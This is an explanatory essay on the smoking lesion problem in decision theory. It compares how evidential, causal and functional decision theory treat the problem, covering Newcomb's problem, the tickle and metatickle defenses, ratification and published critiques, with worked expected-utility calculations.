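# Functional Decision Theory and the Smoking Lesion Problem

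## What is the smoking lesion problem, and why do causal and evidential decision theory disagree about it?

The smoking lesion problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when the outcome is uncertain. In the thought experiment, smoking does not cause lung cancer, but smokers still die of it far more often than non-smokers because a hidden lesion makes people love smoking and gives them cancer. Somebody who knows all this and would enjoy smoking has to decide whether to smoke.

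Philosophers use the case mostly as an objection to evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that you should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on your performing it. Smoking is a sign of the lesion, so on the simplest reading of EDT she should abstain, even though abstaining does nothing for her health. EDT's main rival is causal decision theory (CDT), the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Under CDT she should smoke. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose functional decision theory (FDT), under which she should also smoke, and they count the case as one where FDT does better than EDT.

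Cigarettes cause lung cancer in real life, and readers have to keep ignoring that fact. The wiki entry *Smoking Lesion* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes the problem as "needlessly confusing" for this reason.

### The payoffs

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent with the lesion develops an invariably fatal lung cancer 99% of the time, and an agent without it 1% of the time. She can neither observe nor control whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth 1,000 to her in utility (a number for how much she values an outcome), and she gets that 1,000 even if she dies soon afterwards. Not dying of cancer is worth 1,000,000. That makes four possible outcomes:

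| | No cancer | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |
| Refrain | 1,000,000 | 0 |

In either column she is 1,000 better off if she smokes. Decision theorists say that smoking *dominates* refraining.

But dominance alone can't settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he shouldn't study because he will either pass his exam or fail it, and studying is wasted effort in both cases. He mistakenly treats the columns as fixed, when studying raises his chance of passing. So dominance reasoning is safe only if the columns don't depend on the rows, and EDT and CDT disagree about what "depend" means. Evidentialists take it to mean that the act is evidence about the column, while causalists take it to mean that the act influences the column.

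Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, tells the story of a woman named Susan without using figures, and states an assumption that is only implicit in the numbers above. Once we fix whether Susan has the condition that causes cancer, her smoking has no further correlation with cancer. The condition *screens off* smoking from cancer, so her smoking would give no further evidence about cancer to someone who already knew whether she had the condition. Susan doesn't know, so her smoking may still be evidence for her.

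### Two ways to weigh an act

Causal and evidential decision theorists both calculate an act's expected utility by averaging the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability, but they disagree about which probabilities to use.

Evidentialists use conditional probabilities. The probability of cancer conditional on smoking, P(cancer | smoke), is the probability that she smokes and has cancer divided by the probability that she smokes. (If she is already certain that she won't smoke, this means dividing by zero, and there is no such number.) Write V for the utility of whatever outcome she ends up with, and E for its expected value. EDT is then the rule of choosing the act with the highest

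E(V | act).

To apply the rule she needs one more number, which the story doesn't supply: how reliably smoking indicates the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares build a model in which it is a perfect sign, and they remark that a strong but imperfect one gives the same verdict. If smokers have the lesion and refrainers don't, the sums are:

- Smoke: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000
- Refrain: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

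So she refrains, and it isn't close. This is *naive* EDT, meaning EDT applied to the population statistics, without conditioning on what the agent knows about her own desires and reasoning. (Some evidentialists reply that an agent who can feel her own craving should be using different probabilities, an argument that goes by the name of the tickle defense.)

Under evidential decision theory, abstaining remains the better choice even if the correlation is much weaker. Let d be the probability of the lesion conditional on smoking minus its probability conditional on abstaining. The lesion raises the chance of cancer from 1% to 99%, so cancer is 0.98d more probable conditional on smoking, which lowers the expected utility of smoking by 980,000d. This outweighs the 1,000 gained from smoking once d exceeds about 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. With stakes this lopsided, the recommendation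 depends almost entirely on whether smoking gives *this* agent any evidence of the lesion at all. Abstaining can also come out ahead when the stakes are less lopsided. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, smoking adds 1 to utility, cancer subtracts 10, and the chance of cancer is 80% conditional on smoking and 20% conditional on not smoking. The expected utility is −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining.

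Causalists object that evidence is the wrong thing to look at. If you toss a coin of unknown bias and get heads, you have evidence that the next toss will also come up heads, but the first toss does nothing to bring that about. CDT is the rule of choosing the act with the highest

E(V | do(act)),

where "do" is an operator from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. To evaluate do(smoke), the agent starts with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. She sets the act to "smoke", follows the arrows outward, recalculates whatever the act influences, and leaves everything else as it was. In particular she leaves the causes of the act alone. In the smoking lesion one arrow runs from the lesion to smoking and another from the lesion to cancer, and no arrow leads out of smoking to either of them. Setting the act to "smoke" therefore doesn't touch the probability of cancer.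 Call that probability p:

- Smoke: (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000 = (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000
- Refrain: (1 − p) × 1,000,000

Smoking comes out ahead by exactly 1,000 whatever p is, so a causal decision theorist doesn't need an opinion about how likely cancer is. CDT can also be formulated without Pearl's diagrams. Egan uses the philosopher David Lewis's formulation, in which the agent lists the hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend causally on her acts, and weights each one by how probable she thinks it is *before* supposing that she acts one way or the other. Susan smokes under this formulation too.

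To decide which answer is right, Egan asks readers to put their theories aside, imagine being in Susan's position, and consider whether they would think themselves irrational for smoking. Egan thinks they plainly would not, and argues that EDT is false because a correct theory of rational choice never endorses an irrational act, whereas EDT endorses refraining, which is irrational here. Egan also argues that CDT fails in other cases. Lewis called the evidentialist's mistake "an irrational policy of managing the news". An evidentialist can reply by denying that refraining is irrational or by denying that EDT, properly applied, leads to it.

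### Where the story came from

The problem's premise that smoking and lung cancer share a common cause was once a serious hypothesis. In letters to the *British Medical Journal* (*Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, 1957), the statistician R. A. Fisher complained that researchers had not ruled out such a cause, "in this case the individual genotype". A year later, in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), he added data on twins. Smoking habits were distinctly different in 24% of identical pairs and 51% of fraternal pairs. This is some evidence that genes affect who smokes, but it doesn't show whether the same genes cause cancer.

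Fisher granted that genotype could not explain why lung cancer had become so much more common over time, but he denied that smoking could explain it either. Epidemiologists disagreed with him about smoking. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, their rejection of his hypothesis in the 1950s depended on those time trends, since the disease had spread within a few decades. A study of identical twins in which only one twin smoked did not appear until 1996. It found more lung cancer among the smokers.

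*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts that tobacco companies liked the genetic story because they assumed that people who believed it would keep smoking. But a customer who believed it and followed naive EDT would have quit anyway, because whether cigarettes cause cancer or merely indicate it makes no difference to her decision.

In 1972, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis about a man who thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a genetic disposition causes both smoking and cancer. Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, proposed that the man should ask how probable it is that he *would* get cancer if he *were* to smoke, and should ignore the conditional probability of cancer given that he smokes. Earlier in the letter, Stalnaker wrote that where an act is merely a sign of something good, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of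 reason" to perform it. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed his proposal in 1978 into the first published version of causal decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the smoking lesion problem to Brian Skyrms's 1980 work, and by 2005 Egan could call Susan's predicament a standard example of its kind.

### The same problem with the names changed

Stalnaker's letter also discusses Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor has since gone away.

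If utility equals dollars, taking one box has an expected utility under EDT of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and taking both has 11,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print 999,000 for one-boxing in their EDT calculation, but give the correct 990,000 when they repeat it for FDT.) Under CDT, the contents of box B are already settled, so taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more than taking one, whatever the chance that box B is full.

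The sums match because the two problems have the same structure, as Gibbard and Harper pointed out. Yudkowsky and Soares make the point by taking their model of Newcomb's problem and relabelling its parts:

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Disposition to take both boxes | Lesion |
| Disposition to take one box | No lesion |
| Prediction of two-boxing | Cancer |
| Prediction of one-boxing | No cancer |
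| Box B empty | Death |
| Box B full | Survival |
| Take both boxes | Smoke |
| Take only box B | Refrain |

The predictor's 99% accuracy in Newcomb's problem corresponds to the 99% reliability with which cancer follows the lesion and health follows its absence. In both problems, something the agent's physical act cannot affect determines whether she gets the million, and she then chooses whether to take a sure thousand. Neither theory's formula includes anything that differs between the two cases. A naive evidentialist therefore one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and refrains from smoking in the other, while a causalist two-boxes and smokes.

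For many people each of these packages contains one answer that seems wrong. Refraining looks silly, but so does walking away from Newcomb's boxes with $1,000 when the one-boxers are leaving with a million. Causal decision theorists have a standard reply, which Yudkowsky and Soares trace to James Joyce: refraining from smoking is plainly irrational, one-boxing is irrational by analogy, and Newcomb's predictor just happens to reward irrational people. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares one-boxers to passengers in business class, who are richer than those in economy without the ticket having made them so. It also offers a nice argument from an imaginary friend who has seen inside box B and wants you to do well. Full or empty, the friend would tell you to take both boxes, so you may as well follow the advice without hearing it. (A friend who had seen your medical scan would tell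 you to smoke.)

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) notes that fifty-seven years of debate over Newcomb's problem have still not produced a consensus. The paper argues for two-boxing whenever the predictor uses ordinary statistical methods, and for one-boxing if she simulates the agent's thoughts.

Yudkowsky and Soares judge a decision theory by the utility its followers can expect on average. Suppose agents face Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion, and the lesion is equally common among followers of every theory. The agents can expect 979,000 more from one-boxing than from two-boxing, and 1,000 more from smoking than from refraining. An agent who one-boxes and smokes would therefore do better than followers of causal decision theory, who two-box and smoke, or evidential decision theory, who one-box and refrain.

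Gibbard and Harper argued that no rational agent can consistently one-box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem, and the relabelling shows why their conclusion is hard to avoid. Pointing out that one-boxers end up rich doesn't help, because in the population that naive EDT assumes, people who refrain from smoking end up alive, and by the same margin. To justify both one-boxing and smoking, someone has to find a difference between the predictor and the lesion that appears in neither the conditional probabilities nor the causal arrows, and that matters to what the agent should do. The remaining question is whether a single decision rule can supply that difference, so that an agent who follows it both one-boxes and smokes.

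## How does functional decision theory conclude that you should smoke?

Under FDT, you choose the output of your decision function that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that output. A decision function is a fixed mathematical rule that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. In Newcomb's problem, a good predictor's forecast depends on what the agent's function returns, so an FDT agent counts the contents of box B among the results of her choice. In the smoking lesion problem, however, whether she has the lesion doesn't depend on what her function returns, so she treats her chance of cancer as fixed and smokes.

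Yudkowsky and Soares use "depends" in a specific sense, which they call *subjunctive dependence* and explain with the example of calculators.

### Two calculators

Suppose two calculators both compute 6288 + 1048. They may differ in design, and neither sends the other a signal. If you see one display 7336, you can still be fairly sure that the other does too, barring a malfunction. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behavior of both subjunctively depends on that function. If the sum were (impossibly) different, both displays would be different.

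Calculators on Earth share some history, but their answers would match even without a common cause, since a calculator built by aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently would agree too. Plenty of correlations involve no subjunctive dependence. Suppose the calculator in Paris is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. If somebody had bought a green one in Paris, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies the Paris calculator's display would have written something else if it had displayed something else.

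On this view, Newcomb's predictor has a model of the agent that is accurate enough to return what the agent's own function will return. When an FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, she imagines her function returning "both", so she also imagines that the predictor's model returned "both" and that box B is probably empty. When she imagines smoking, she imagines her function returning "smoke" but her arteries staying as they were, because the lesion doesn't result from a prediction of what she will do.

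### Binding yourself in advance

Another argument for treating the two problems differently doesn't need the new notion. Yudkowsky and Soares credit it to Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), which describes a forerunner of FDT. In this argument, a causal decision theorist is offered two binding commitments. One obliges her to take only box B, and takes effect before the predictor makes a forecast. The other obliges her not to smoke, and takes effect before the cancer spreads.

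The causalist readily accepts the commitment to one-box, because it will almost certainly cause the predictor to forecast one-boxing and fill box B. She turns down the commitment not to smoke, because she would lose 1,000 in enjoyment without improving her chance of survival. Making that offer before the lesion forms wouldn't help, since promising not to smoke doesn't prevent lesions. So the two problems differ by her own standards, even though their numbers match.

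This is not enough to establish Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion, because a causalist can pay for the commitment beforehand and still insist that an agent without one should take both boxes, now that the money is in place. They also need the premise that if it is rational to commit yourself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had. Causalists deny this premise. The dispute doesn't matter for smoking, because nobody in this story would want to commit to refraining.

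### Two functions and one body

For FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares keep CDT's "do" operator and move the place where the agent applies it. She chooses the act with the highest

E(V | do(my function's output = act)).

An FDT agent's diagram has a node for the output of her decision function, and its arrows represent logical dependence as well as causation. She sets that node, rather than her act, to "smoke" or "refrain". In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the node to both her act and the prediction, but in the smoking lesion problem, an arrow runs to her act and none runs to cancer. A causal decision theorist can use the same diagram for both problems by changing the labels, while an FDT agent needs a different diagram for each.

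The lesion makes people love smoking, and an agent's goals are among the inputs to her decision. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore use two utility functions, one in which smoking is worth 1,000 (with the lesion) and one in which it is worth −1 (without it). This gives two decision functions, the craver's and the non-craver's. Fiona, their FDT agent, runs the craver's function if she has the lesion and the non-craver's if she doesn't, but she can't tell which one she is running.

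Take the case where Fiona does have the lesion. Let p be the probability she gives to having it (not, as earlier, the probability of cancer), and let q be the probability she gives to the non-craver's function returning "smoke". Her chance of survival is 1% with the lesion and 99% without it, which is worth 10,000 and 990,000 respectively. She compares:

- Smoke: p × 11,000 + (1 − p) × (990,000 + 1,000q)
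- Refrain: p × 10,000 + (1 − p) × (990,000 + 1,000q)

The sums differ only in the part multiplied by p. The rest covers the possibility that she has no lesion. In that case, the other function controls her body, so her present reasoning doesn't affect what she does. She values smoking at 1,000 even there because she judges every outcome by her actual tastes, although she doesn't know she has them. Yudkowsky and Soares leave q open, but its correct value is 0, because a non-craver who reasons the same way finds that smoking would leave her slightly worse off, and refrains.

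With p = 0.2 and q = 0, the expected value of smoking is 794,200 and that of refraining is 794,000, so smoking gains 200, or 1,000p. A CDT agent with the same beliefs would value smoking at 795,000, a gain of 1,000, because she intervenes on her physical act and so imagines her body smoking whether or not she has the lesion. Fiona intervenes on a function that moves her body only if she has the lesion, which she thinks has a one in five chance of being true. She still decides to smoke, provided p isn't zero.

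Imagine a town of such FDT agents, a fifth of whom have the lesion. Everybody with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, so in this town smoking is a perfect sign of the lesion. Smokers average 11,000 and abstainers 990,000, the same figures that lead a naive evidentialist to abstain. But the town as a whole averages 794,200, and if all the smokers quit, that would fall to 794,000, with just as many deaths. Fiona can know all this and still smoke. If she notices that she has decided to smoke and must therefore have the lesion, p rises to 1 and the gain from smoking rises to the full 1,000.

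Yudkowsky and Soares assume that cancer doesn't depend on Fiona's decision when they draw the diagram, which is an input to the formula. They leave out the arrow from her function to cancer because of how lesions work in the story, and the calculation then follows from the diagram. It therefore can't give anyone who doubts the diagram a reason to accept it.

### Murder Lesion

The smoking lesion is an easy test for FDT because smoking dominates refraining. The philosopher James Joyce's Murder Lesion is a harder test, which Levinstein and Soares (2020) discuss in *Cheating Death in Damascus* as an alleged counterexample.

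You are aiming a gun at a despot, and you care only about what happens to your country. A fifth of the population has a lesion that makes people bolder but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. A hit is worth +10, a miss is worth −30 because it enrages the despot, and not shooting is worth 0.

If your chance of having the lesion is 20%, the expected value of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so you should shoot. But two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so the expected value conditional on shooting is about −16.7. This is also a problem for CDT, because the more confident a CDT agent becomes that she will shoot, the more likely she thinks it is that she has the lesion, and the worse shooting looks. On Joyce's account, she deliberates until she thinks she has a 25% chance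 of having the lesion, when shooting and not shooting both have an expected value of 0.

What about an FDT agent? One might copy the causal diagram and simply replace the act with the output of her function, keeping the arrow that runs into it from the lesion. Levinstein and Soares reject this. Once you fix a function's inputs, you have fixed its output, and a lesion can no more alter that than it can alter the sum of 6288 and 1048. What a lesion can alter is which function controls the body. (The derivation for smoking relies on the same idea, with the lesion choosing between the craver's function and the non-craver's.)

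Joyce's story doesn't specify how much control FDT has over what a person does, so Levinstein and Soares supply a model. Everybody is born with either shooter wiring or abstainer wiring. With probability y, the wiring determines whether the person shoots or abstains; otherwise, the person follows FDT. People with the lesion have shooter wiring with probability x, and people without it have abstainer wiring with probability x.

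When the wiring takes over, her reasoning has no effect on what she does. When it doesn't, her chance of having the lesion is still 20%, so returning "shoot" gains her 2. Her overall gain from returning "shoot" is therefore 2(1 − y), which doesn't depend on x, so the FDT agent shoots unless she has no control at all (y = 1).

If x and y are both 0.9, people who shoot average about −11.8 and people who don't average 0. Yet the population averages −3.94 if FDT returns "shoot" and −4.14 if it returns "abstain". As in the town of smokers, people who perform the act do much worse than those who don't, but the population as a whole does slightly better because FDT returns it.

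The model doesn't quite fit Joyce's numbers. If everybody in the population has this wiring and FDT returns "shoot", no values of x and y make 80% of people with the lesion shoot and only 10% of the others. Levinstein and Soares offer the model as one specification among many. They acknowledge that others may have different correct answers, but they know of none that creates a problem for FDT.

### Where lesions end and predictors begin

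The predictors discussed so far model the agent's reasoning, but many predictors, like the lesion, don't model anyone's. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) describes one predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and another who has painted the transparent box your favorite color, knowing that you will struggle to leave it behind. Neither runs anything like your decision function, so an FDT agent should apparently treat their predictions as she treats the lesion, and take both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, FDT would lead to two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the intuitive case for one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works.

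Levinstein and Soares accept two-boxing in a case of their own. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor bases its prediction on eye color alone. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes. That seems right, since box B is empty whatever she does, and taking only that box would leave her with nothing.

However, an EDT agent who knows her own eye color also two-boxes, because her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. The example shows that FDT doesn't lead to one-boxing against every reliable predictor, but FDT and EDT differ here only if the agent doesn't know her eye color.

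Abram Demski, a researcher sympathetic to FDT, replied in the comments on MacAskill's critique that it isn't clear we want to one-box against such weak predictors. Demski also thought the Scottish case might involve some dependence. If you two-box because of a fairy tale that a tenth of Scots grew up with, then when you suppose that you choose differently, you might also have to suppose that those Scots do, which would slightly shift the statistic the predictor relies on.

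MacAskill also worries that small steps can turn a lesion into a predictor. His example starts with a lesion-like process that both inclines people to one-box and causes there to be money in their box. An FDT agent ignores the correlation and takes both boxes. MacAskill then adds someone who inspects the process and fills the box if it is the one-boxing kind. If this person counts as a predictor, the FDT agent should take one box, even though the same process still determines whose boxes contain money. We can vary how much the inspector understands, from nothing to everything, and FDT's recommendation has to change somewhere in between. He finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much.

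An FDT agent can answer part of this. If the inspector looks only at the process, and the process doesn't depend on what her function returns, then the money doesn't depend on it either, however clever the inspector is. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) applies this reasoning to a predictor who checks for a gene that correlates 99.9% with two-boxing, and concludes that the agent should take both boxes and hope to have the right gene.

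The case gets harder when the inspector starts using what he finds to work out how the agent would reason. Demski replies that every theory based on expected utility has tipping points, because a slight change in the numbers can always change which act is best. Suppose one-boxing, rather than two-boxing, would raise the chance of a full box by d. With the usual payoffs, one-boxing is the better choice once d exceeds 0.001. If d rises gradually as the inspector improves, the recommendation flips at a point where the two acts are worth almost the same, so the flip is tolerable. But the reply assumes that subjunctive dependence comes in degrees, and the real problem is that nobody has a general method for working out d for a half-competent inspector.

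The precommitment argument suggests a rough test, which is whether you would benefit from committing to a choice before the predictor makes her forecast. You would if she is going to simulate you, but not if she is going to look at your eyes or your genes. The test doesn't work if she made her forecast before you were born, though Levinstein and Soares think the forecast can still depend on your decision in that case.

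The answer can also depend on what the hidden condition is. In one of Egan's cases, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and she is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Levinstein and Soares take psychopathy to be a matter of how a person would act in various circumstances, so whether the agent is a psychopath depends on what her decision function returns. An FDT agent therefore doesn't press. If the lesion were only a disposition to choose smoking, and that disposition caused cancer, an FDT agent would not smoke, for the same reason. She smokes in the original problem because the lesion is damage to an artery, which doesn't depend on her decision function.

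### Supposing that the function returns something else

MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign wherever ours doesn't, and no minus sign wherever ours does. Whether it computes the same function as ours depends on whether people in that country use the sign to mean "negative" or "positive". MacAskill concludes that there is no fact about which function a physical process computes until somebody interprets it. If he is right, there is also no fact about whether a predictor is running *your* function.

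The pragmatic version of FDT avoids this problem by letting the agent treat her decisions and some process in the world as varying together if she can find a translation between them, test it, and benefit from it. Otherwise she follows CDT. She has no plausible translation from decisions to lesions, so she smokes.

Schwarz (2018) raises a different objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. If the craver's function returns "smoke", it does so by mathematical necessity. To evaluate refraining, Fiona then has to suppose that it returns "refrain", which is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Schwarz knows of no good model for such suppositions. In mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so on this supposition she would both get cancer and not get it. If she blocks those inferences, her revised probabilities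 may no longer obey the laws of probability. It also isn't clear what she should hold fixed, such as whether the function would still give the same answers to other problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this. They call working out subjunctive dependencies from observation "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT, and Levinstein and Soares say there is still no full theory. In their defense, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false, and that a CDT agent also has to be given a diagram. But they grant that Pearl has explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, and that nobody has done the same for logical ones. Demski calls the problem "a grave difficulty" and suspects that CDT can't ultimately avoid it either.

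Schwarz's question about what to hold fixed applies directly to smoking, because Fiona holds q fixed while she varies the output of the craver's function. The two functions are nearly identical, so perhaps their outputs should change together. Suppose that switching the craver's output from "refrain" to "smoke" raised q by r. The gain from smoking would then be 1,000p + 1,000(1 − p)r. If r is 1, the gain is 1,000, the same as under CDT. With p = 0.2, the gain is positive as long as r is above −0.25. It is hard to see why one function should become so much less likely to return "smoke" because the other returns it. So Fiona can be quite unsure about the logical connections between the two functions and still smoke, as long as the probability of the lesion stays fixed.

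Whether it does stay fixed depends on what she supposes. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) considers replacing the impossible supposition with simply learning that your function returns "smoke". You would then expect to have the lesion, so you would refrain, as under naive EDT. But in Yudkowsky and Soares's diagram, Fiona would learn nothing about her arteries from learning that *the craver's function* returns "smoke", because she doesn't know whether that function is hers. If she learned instead that *her own* function returns "smoke", whichever function that is, she would expect to have the lesion.

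## Can an evidential decision theorist smoke too?

An evidential decision theorist can smoke if she already knows everything about the lesion that she could learn from her own smoking. EDT uses her own probabilities, given everything she knows, and a person who loves cigarettes usually knows that she does. Her craving gives her evidence of the lesion before she decides, so smoking adds no further evidence and still gives her 1,000. Philosophers call this argument the *tickle defense*, after the urge (the "tickle") felt before the act.

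### The craving comes first

In this argument, the lesion works by making people crave cigarettes, and the agent can tell whether she has the craving. Among people with the craving, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who don't. So the craving screens off smoking from the lesion.

Suppose a town has 1,000 inhabitants, 200 of whom have the lesion. Of those 200, 90% crave cigarettes, and so do 10% of the other 800. Half of the people with cravings smoke and half don't, for reasons unrelated to the lesion, such as whether their spouses mind the smell. Nobody else smokes.

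| | People | With the lesion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cravers who smoke | 130 | 90 | 69% |
| Cravers who refrain | 130 | 90 | 69% |
| Everybody else | 740 | 20 | 3% |

A naive evidentialist compares the smokers with everyone who refrains. Of the smokers, 69% have the lesion, against 110 of the 870 refrainers, or 13%. With the usual payoffs, smoking comes to about 312,500 and refraining to about 866,100, so she refrains. But an agent who feels the craving should ignore the bottom row. Her probability of having the lesion is about 0.69 whatever she does, which gives:

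- Smoke: about 312,500
- Refrain: about 311,500

The evidential decision theorist smokes because she expects the same gain of 1,000 as a causal decision theorist. If she refrained, she would only move from the first row to the second.

EDT's formula is unchanged here. The forum post *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* explains that enjoying smoking is what correlates with cancer, and that the enjoyment is there whether or not you choose to smoke.

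Neal finds the defense "perhaps too clever" and wonders whether people who say you should smoke are applying CDT by intuition, with the tickle as an afterthought. They may well be, but critics of EDT use the case to show that EDT gives the wrong answer, and for an agent who knows about her craving, EDT gives the right one. Neal also cites a remark by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), that if you can sense the tickle, you aren't in a real smoking lesion problem, meaning one that could help us choose between the theories.

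### From tickles to metatickles

Some influences on a choice produce no sensation. Between 1981 and 1984, Ellery Eells gave a stronger version of the defense that relies on *metatickles*, which are propositions about the agent's own beliefs and desires. Huttegger (2023) sets out this version and tries to repair it in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Eells assumes that a common cause can lead a rational agent to perform an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best, and that she believes this too. If she also knows her beliefs and desires, she knows about everything through which the lesion could have affected her choice. This holds whether the lesion makes her crave nicotine or overestimate how elegant she looks when smoking.

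Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT in *The Logic of Decision*, argued along similar lines in 1981. In his view, an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation. Her act may look like evidence when she starts deliberating, but by the end she has taken that evidence into account.

Brian Skyrms thought deliberation might not get her there. Huttegger presents Skyrms's model for Newcomb's problem, which also applies to the smoking lesion if we change the labels. Whenever one act has the higher expected utility, the agent becomes more confident that she will perform it. Her confidence is itself information about her, so the gap between her probability of the lesion if she smokes and her probability of it if she refrains shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either act.

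Suppose she starts out undecided. The gap is wide, so refraining looks better and she leans towards it, which narrows the gap. When the gap falls to about a tenth of a percentage point, the two acts are worth the same and she stops. If she leaned any further, smoking would look better and she would lean back towards it. She ends up almost sure that she will refrain, but with what Skyrms called "nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent who is nearly certain from the start that she will smoke becomes fully certain of it.

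Eells replied that agents feel some urgency about reaching a decision and so avoid getting stuck. Huttegger objects that this urgency isn't part of EDT's utilities, so Eells has arguably invented a new theory rather than defended EDT. Huttegger instead stops tying the gap to how certain the agent is. In his model, she keeps learning about her inclinations, and the gap keeps closing, even when the two acts tie. It would be odd for a careful thinker to stop just because of a tie. She may lean towards refraining for a while, but eventually the gap becomes small enough for smoking to look better, and she ends up certain that she will smoke.

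That result assumes that the gap closes, or nearly closes. Huttegger defends this assumption only for an agent who acts "with integrity", meaning that her choice depends only on her beliefs, her utilities and a decision rule she regards as correct. If she suspects that something else also influences her choice, her act may still be evidence even after she deliberates.

Other critics doubt that the defense works in every case. Sobel (1986) argues in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* that Eells's kind of deliberation would not always settle on the right act, even if it removed every misleading correlation. In *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988), Sobel adds that ideal evidentialists and causalists would still disagree in some problems where neither act dominates. Khan (2023) finds in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* that Huttegger's approach gives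 no resolute answer in unstable problems, where leaning towards one act makes the other look better. These criticisms don't strengthen the smoking lesion as an objection to EDT, because smoking dominates in that problem and an evidentialist therefore smokes once the gap has closed.

### Ratification

In 1983, Jeffrey proposed another repair called *ratification*, which requires that an act still look best on the assumption that you have decided on it. This makes sense only if you can decide on an act and then not do it, as when you decide to smoke but drop your only cigarette down a drain.

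Suppose an agent in the town can't tell whether she has the craving. If she decides to smoke, she takes that as a sign that she resembles the 130 smokers, and if she decides to refrain, as a sign that she resembles the 870 refrainers. She then checks each decision:

| Decision | Chance of lesion | Value of smoking | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| To smoke | 69% | 312,500 | 311,500 |
| To refrain | 13% | 867,100 | 866,100 |

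Whichever decision she has made, actually smoking is better by 1,000, so only the decision to smoke passes Jeffrey's test. She needs to know only what she has decided, not anything about her desires, as long as the lesion doesn't affect whether she carries out her decision.

An evidentialist might reasonably object to this. Deciding to refrain is much better news than deciding to smoke (866,100 against 312,500), yet under Jeffrey's test she may not act on it. The tickle defense applies EDT's rule unchanged to better information, whereas ratification adds a second rule that can override the first. An agent who smokes only because of ratification is therefore following an amended theory rather than EDT itself.

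In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe ratification and Eells's metatickle defense as ways of pushing the agent's probability for one of the acts to zero, so that she can't consider it. In the smoking lesion, that act would be refraining. Eells did expect an agent to be nearly certain of her choice by the time she makes it, but the simple tickle defense doesn't depend on that. A craver in the town can think she is equally likely to smoke or refrain, and smoking still has the higher expected utility.

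### How well does she have to know herself?

David Lewis accepted in 1981 that the tickle defense works for a fully rational agent, if being fully rational includes knowing yourself. But he thought a decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational, such as someone who can't quite tell how strong her desires are until she acts.

With the usual payoffs, a very small amount of self-doubt is enough to cause trouble. Suppose an agent in the town is 99% sure that she has the craving, and thinks that if she has it she is as likely to smoke as not. If she smokes, she must have the craving, because nobody smokes without it, and her probability of having the lesion is 0.692. If she refrains, she has slight evidence that she lacks the craving, and the probability falls to 0.679. The difference is little more than one percentage point, but refraining now comes to about 324,400,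 against 312,500 for smoking. She would have to be about 99.92% sure of her craving before EDT let her smoke. (If survival were worth 10,000 rather than 1,000,000, being 99% sure would be plenty.)

Huttegger replies to Lewis that every theory of rational choice idealizes. A causal decision theorist has to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which may also be beyond an ordinary person. He thinks we should compare the best versions of the two theories and ask separately who can follow them. This is a fair way to compare theories, but it doesn't help the agent who is 99% sure of her craving. If she follows EDT rather than CDT, she gives up a pleasure because of a lesion she can't affect.

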